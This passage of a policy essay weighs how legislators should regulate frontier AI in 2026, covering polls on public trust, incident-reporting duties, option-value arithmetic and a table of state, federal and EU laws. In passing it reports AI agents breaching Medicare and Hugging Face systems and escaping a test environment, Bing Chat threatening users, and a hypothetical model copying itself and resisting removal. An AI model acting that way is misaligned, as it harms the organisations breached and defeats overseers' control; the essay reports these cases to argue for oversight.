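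Americans trust government on AI little more than they trust companies. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May, two-thirds said government policy certainly or probably would not make sure AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). A September survey of 2,051 adults by the same pollsters found that people also doubted companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll of US adults, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About eight in ten still called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% said AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

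It is consistent to distrust the government and want it to do more. In March, Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Only 5% thought organisations that represent their interests were leading AI development, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 76% in the same survey said companies weren't open enough about how they use AI, and 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. By September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The question didn't specify who would set the standards or what they would cost, so the result shows support for outside checks in general, not for any particular bill.

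### What would make trust warranted

For at least 29 days, only people at OpenAI and those they had told knew about the Medicare breach. Two checks were missing. A duty to report within a fixed time would have removed the company's discretion over when to tell Australia. Legal protection for whistleblowers would have let an employee who thought the delay was wrong warn the Australian government without risking her career.

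Neither would have helped before 12 August, because OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. An outside auditor with direct access to the agents' records might have noticed it and could have told somebody other than the company's board. METR's work on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can do this when a company lets them in. But as the groups that wrote to the Senate complained, voluntary arrangements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

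Penalties give a company a reason to report its own breaches. Suppose, with invented figures, that admitting a breach would cost a company $50 million in lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that it will be found out, lose the same business and also pay a fine. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × ($50 million + the fine), so silence is cheaper than admitting the breach unless the fine is above $200 million. If auditors and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine above $50 million would be enough. Without them, legislators would have to rely on fines so large that a court or a later government might refuse to impose them.

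The penalty should be mainly for concealing a breach. If a company paid the same fine whether or not it reported a breach, a reporting duty would give its staff a reason not to look for one. Australia seems to have understood this, since its plans offer some protection from penalties to companies that report in time.

Governments need checks of the same kind. A regulator that publishes its findings, answers to a legislature and has to explain why it did or didn't impose a penalty gives people some evidence of how reliable it is. In Slovic's study, the only good news item that raised trust substantially described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

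## Wait for evidence or legislate now?

A legislator who wants outside checks on AI companies still has to decide when to impose them. If she writes rules before anyone knows how advanced AI fails, she may require the wrong precautions. If she waits until the failures are obvious, so many businesses may depend on the systems that changing them is expensive, or a disaster may already have happened. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

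### The veto of SB 1047

California faced this choice in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for practices "rooted in science and fact". It also quotes an open letter to Newsom from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

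Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, so it would miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. That is a good reason to want evidence first. A law passed in 2022, for example, might have made developers test chatbots for offensive language, which would have done nothing about agents that break into other companies' computers.

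Some supporters of evidence-based policy would demand more proof for some laws than for others. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors would require strong evidence of a risk before "highly committal" policy, which leaves room to act on weaker evidence when a measure commits a government to very little.

### How a demand for proof can block the proof

Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof can stop anyone from gathering the evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it, so outside researchers couldn't learn which decisions had caused it. A company has little reason to publish such a report unless the law requires one. If legislators won't require one until they have evidence of danger, they may wait indefinitely.

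The published evidence is also a biased sample. Researchers can measure a model's score on a standard test much more easily than its effect on society, and one review found that many safety tests mostly measured how capable a model was. AI companies also employ or fund many of the researchers. Five of Bommasani's co-authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and the original article didn't disclose these ties.

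Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of doubt to delay regulation for years. They print a sentence from the Lofgren letter beside congressional testimony on tobacco from 1965 and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are strikingly similar, but a sincere request for evidence would sound much the same. The comparison is a reason to ask who is calling for delay and what evidence would satisfy them.

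More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packages is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks is a reason to pass process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for process regulation and find that the European Union and all six countries they examined, including the United States and China, could do much more to meet them.

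This argument supports a duty to report incidents, but it can't justify banning a model, because a ban is substantive. It is also compatible with most of what Bommasani and his co-authors asked for, since a reporting duty isn't "highly committal". Newsom seems to have made a similar distinction a year after the veto, when he signed SB 53, which mostly sets out what developers must publish and report.

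Process rules also have drawbacks. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits and data-sharing in a June draft of the federal FRONTIER Act could endanger trade secrets. The bill introduced in July would let developers black out trade secrets in what they publish, though the most closely supervised companies would still have to show their auditors everything.

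### Paying to keep a choice open

A traveller who may have to cancel a trip might pay $50 extra for a refundable ticket. Even if she ends up travelling, the $50 let her put off the decision until she knew more. Economists call the most she should pay for this flexibility its option value. Cass Sunstein builds option value into his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which a government should pay something now to keep its later choices open when a loss would be irreversible and nobody is sure how likely it is.

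The principle applies only if people will learn something by waiting. It also applies to harm from regulation. If a halt let another country take a permanent lead, that harm would be irreversible too, even if Congress repealed the halt a year later.

Suppose a law costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 800 that has a 2% chance of happening (invented figures). With no law at all, the expected loss is 0.02 × 800 = 16, so the law is worth passing. But the legislator could also wait and pass it only if a warning arrives. Let w be the chance that she gets a usable warning in time, if the loss is on its way. Her expected costs are:

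- Act now: 5
- Wait: 0.02 × [5w + 800(1 − w)] = 16 − 15.9w

Waiting is cheaper when 16 − 15.9w is less than 5, so w, the chance of a warning, must be above about 69%. That threshold would fall to 38% if the chance of the loss were 1% and rise to 94% if it were 10%. False alarms would raise these figures slightly, because she would sometimes pay for the law unnecessarily.

A warning is usable only if something goes wrong on a small scale first, somebody notices, the news reaches legislators, and a law takes effect before the large failure. Even if each of these steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, w is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which isn't quite enough to justify waiting.

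She could also improve her chances of a warning. Suppose w is 50% now, and a duty to report incidents would raise it to 90% at a cost of 0.5. The table shows the expected cost of each policy.

| Chance of the loss | Wait, with no reporting duty | Require reports, then wait | Pass the full law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 2% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 10% | 40.3 | 9.0 | 5 |

Requiring reports has the lowest expected cost of the policies whenever the chance of the loss is between about 0.16% and 5.3%. So a reporting duty can make it reasonable to wait for evidence when waiting without one would be reckless. But if the chance of the loss is 2%, the duty must raise w above about 72%. Otherwise, she should pass the full law at once.

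### Did anyone act on this year's warnings?

The breaches by AI agents in 2026 show that smaller failures can come before a catastrophe, but also that people can miss them. OpenAI missed its agent's breach of Medicare for weeks. Other dangers may give less warning. For example, a terrorist who used a model to design a virus would try to keep it secret.

Congress at first seemed to respond quickly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, the second of which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. Representative Erin Houchin cited the agents' escape in a statement from Obernolte's office supporting the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Ted Lieu said the hacks made the AI Kill Switch Act more urgent (Lieu's office, 2026).

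But both bills were largely ready before the news broke. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft. The attack gave legislators a reason to hurry with bills they already had. That is a reason to draft laws early, even for someone who would rather wait to pass them.

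It may also explain why the AI Kill Switch Act fits the attack badly. The bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would reach a similar case. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a non-lawyer, takes this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment.

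Congress slowed down after July. A House committee had approved 11 bills taken from the June draft, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow". In early December his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill, and he hadn't agreed to her changes.

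Even if Congress had voted quickly, protection would have taken time to begin. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. If Congress passed it on 31 December, those duties would begin about 17 months after the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack would therefore give enough warning for rules like these only if the disaster came at least that much later.

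A worse incident might make Congress move faster, and 2026 was an election year. Members of both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a rapid-response body for AI failures. State legislatures have also acted without waiting for a disaster, though not always successfully. A Utah safety bill cleared a House committee without dissent in early 2026, then died in the state Senate after the Trump administration called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One year's record is too short to estimate w, but it gives little reason to put w above 69%.

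### The laws and the bills

Three American states and the European Union have laws on frontier AI, and Congress has several proposals. The table shows the main laws and proposals as of early December 2026. The entries for the two House bills describe the versions that were introduced, with some details from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Trahan's office. The entry for Anthropic's draft, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, is based on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

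| Measure | Harm threshold | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
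| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | Frontier developers | Annual independent audits | – | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI | No figure; "systemic risk" | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Document models; for the strictest group, test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
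| FRONTIER Act | Same as SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers that spend over $1 billion or $10 billion on AI in three years | Publish model reports and report incidents; larger developers also need safety plans and audits | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | In House committee; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or a loss of control that harms nobody | Systems that took over $100 million of computing, if the operator earns at least $500 million a year from them | Keep the ability to shut systems down, report incidents within 15 days, obey emergency orders | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | In House committee |
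| Anthropic's draft | Same as SB 53, for a block on a model | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Test models, publish safety plans, accept outside reviews, report incidents | – | Private draft |

Several measures use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion because their drafters borrowed California's wording, so the match isn't evidence that 50 is the right number. The penalties differ much more. California could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.002% of that revenue. The same company could face a $365 million penalty for a year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act, and the EU could fine it $1.5 billion.

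The measures also differ in who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to stop a model. Senate negotiators are discussing a separate bill that would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge those decisions in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

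Other proposals rely on lawsuits. Trahan's CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, as Crowell & Moring explains. Lawsuits let courts learn from actual cases, but they compensate victims only after the harm is done.

Some provisions would limit what lawmakers could do later. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, so no state could try something better if the federal rules proved inadequate. Trahan's revised version would allow stricter state laws. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, made a similar objection to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal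 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That objection is stronger against state laws on everyday uses of AI than against these catastrophic-risk laws, which place most of their duties on very large companies.

The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

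### How probable is a "material" risk?

None of these measures specifies a minimum probability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to large-scale harm, according to the text at Counsel Stack, a legal database. The FRONTIER Act and a bill text from the New York State Senate use the same phrase.

In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate that kind of harm. It doesn't have to be likely. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked can foresee that someone may slip, even if 999 in 1,000 customers will cross safely. Dangers that nobody could have thought of aren't foreseeable, but AI-assisted weapons and loss of control are now easy to anticipate because the statutes describe them.

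"Material" sets a higher bar, though exactly how high is unclear. In a 1988 case about company disclosures, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts read the AI laws the same way, a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic could be material even if the same chance of a $1.1 billion loss was not. A judge could instead decide that a material risk has to be reasonably likely, however severe the harm. Legislators who want to avoid that reading should state in the law that a small chance of an enormous harm can be material.

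This uncertainty matters less for disclosure laws than it seems to, because they cover companies based on computing power and revenue. A large developer in California must publish a safety plan even if it thinks the risk is one in a billion. Under the provisions at Counsel Stack, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The wording affects what the plan and summaries must discuss.

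Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would have to make the more difficult judgement of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%, so an assessor who estimates 1% would approve it and one who estimates 3% would not. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unreliable probabilities applies fully here. A very beneficial model could also pass without a cheap safeguard that would have made it much less dangerous. A better test would be whether the developer has taken every precaution that is worth its cost.

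The emergency power in the same bill requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". In everyday English, "imminent" suggests that a disaster is about to happen, but a risk can be present while the disaster remains unlikely. A developer's lawyers would argue that the disaster must be about to happen, and the government's that a present risk is enough, perhaps during an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by allowing an order only after an incident has occurred. Nobody then needs to forecast a disaster, but the department couldn't use the power to prevent the first incident.

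### What do the rules cost?

No independent study appears to have measured what any of these laws costs developers or how much innovation it prevents. The trade group's $600 billion estimate doesn't isolate the effects of these laws, because it covers state AI laws in general, which deal with much more than catastrophic risk.

The smallest developer that would need an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a $5 million audit (the invented price used earlier) would add about 1.5% to its spending. Staff time could cost more than the auditor's fee, and a delayed release could cost more than either. The companies have figures for both, but they have an interest in overstating them.

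Leading developers kept releasing new models through 2026 with SB 53 in force, so its disclosure requirements didn't stop development. They may still have slowed it, and nobody can observe how fast the same companies would have moved without the law. A legislature could narrow this gap in the evidence by requiring regulators to publish compliance costs and review times. Anyone who wants evidence before regulation should support publishing these figures as readily as incident reports.

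### Measures for low and high probabilities

Incident reports, published safety plans and whistleblower protection are worth having across a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe. They are cheap and improve the chance of a warning in time to act, so even a legislator who wants to wait for evidence has a reason to vote for them. Audits cost more, so the probability must be somewhat higher to justify them.

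The ability to shut a model down belongs in the same group. It is close to a pure option, since a company may never use it but can't add it in the middle of an emergency. The government's power to order a shutdown is also an option, but officials could abuse it. Time limits and court review reduce that danger and make it easier to support granting the power before it is needed.

Approval before release, limits on how fast capabilities can grow, and halts are different because their costs begin immediately and continue whether or not the danger is real. Under the hypothetical prices used earlier to compare policies, a legislator who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can support a halt only if the catastrophe she has in mind is extinction and she is confident that a halt would make it less likely.

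She could also vote now for a strict measure that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require models to be approved before release once independent auditors confirm that one has copied itself to outside computers and resisted removal. Bommasani and his co-authors want a plan of this general kind, which matches policies to conditions, but Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal is too vague to carry out. Legislators could answer that complaint by naming the event and who decides whether it has happened. Congress would then have done the slow work before the warning arrived. Choosing the event well is difficult, because a catastrophe might begin with one the law doesn't name.
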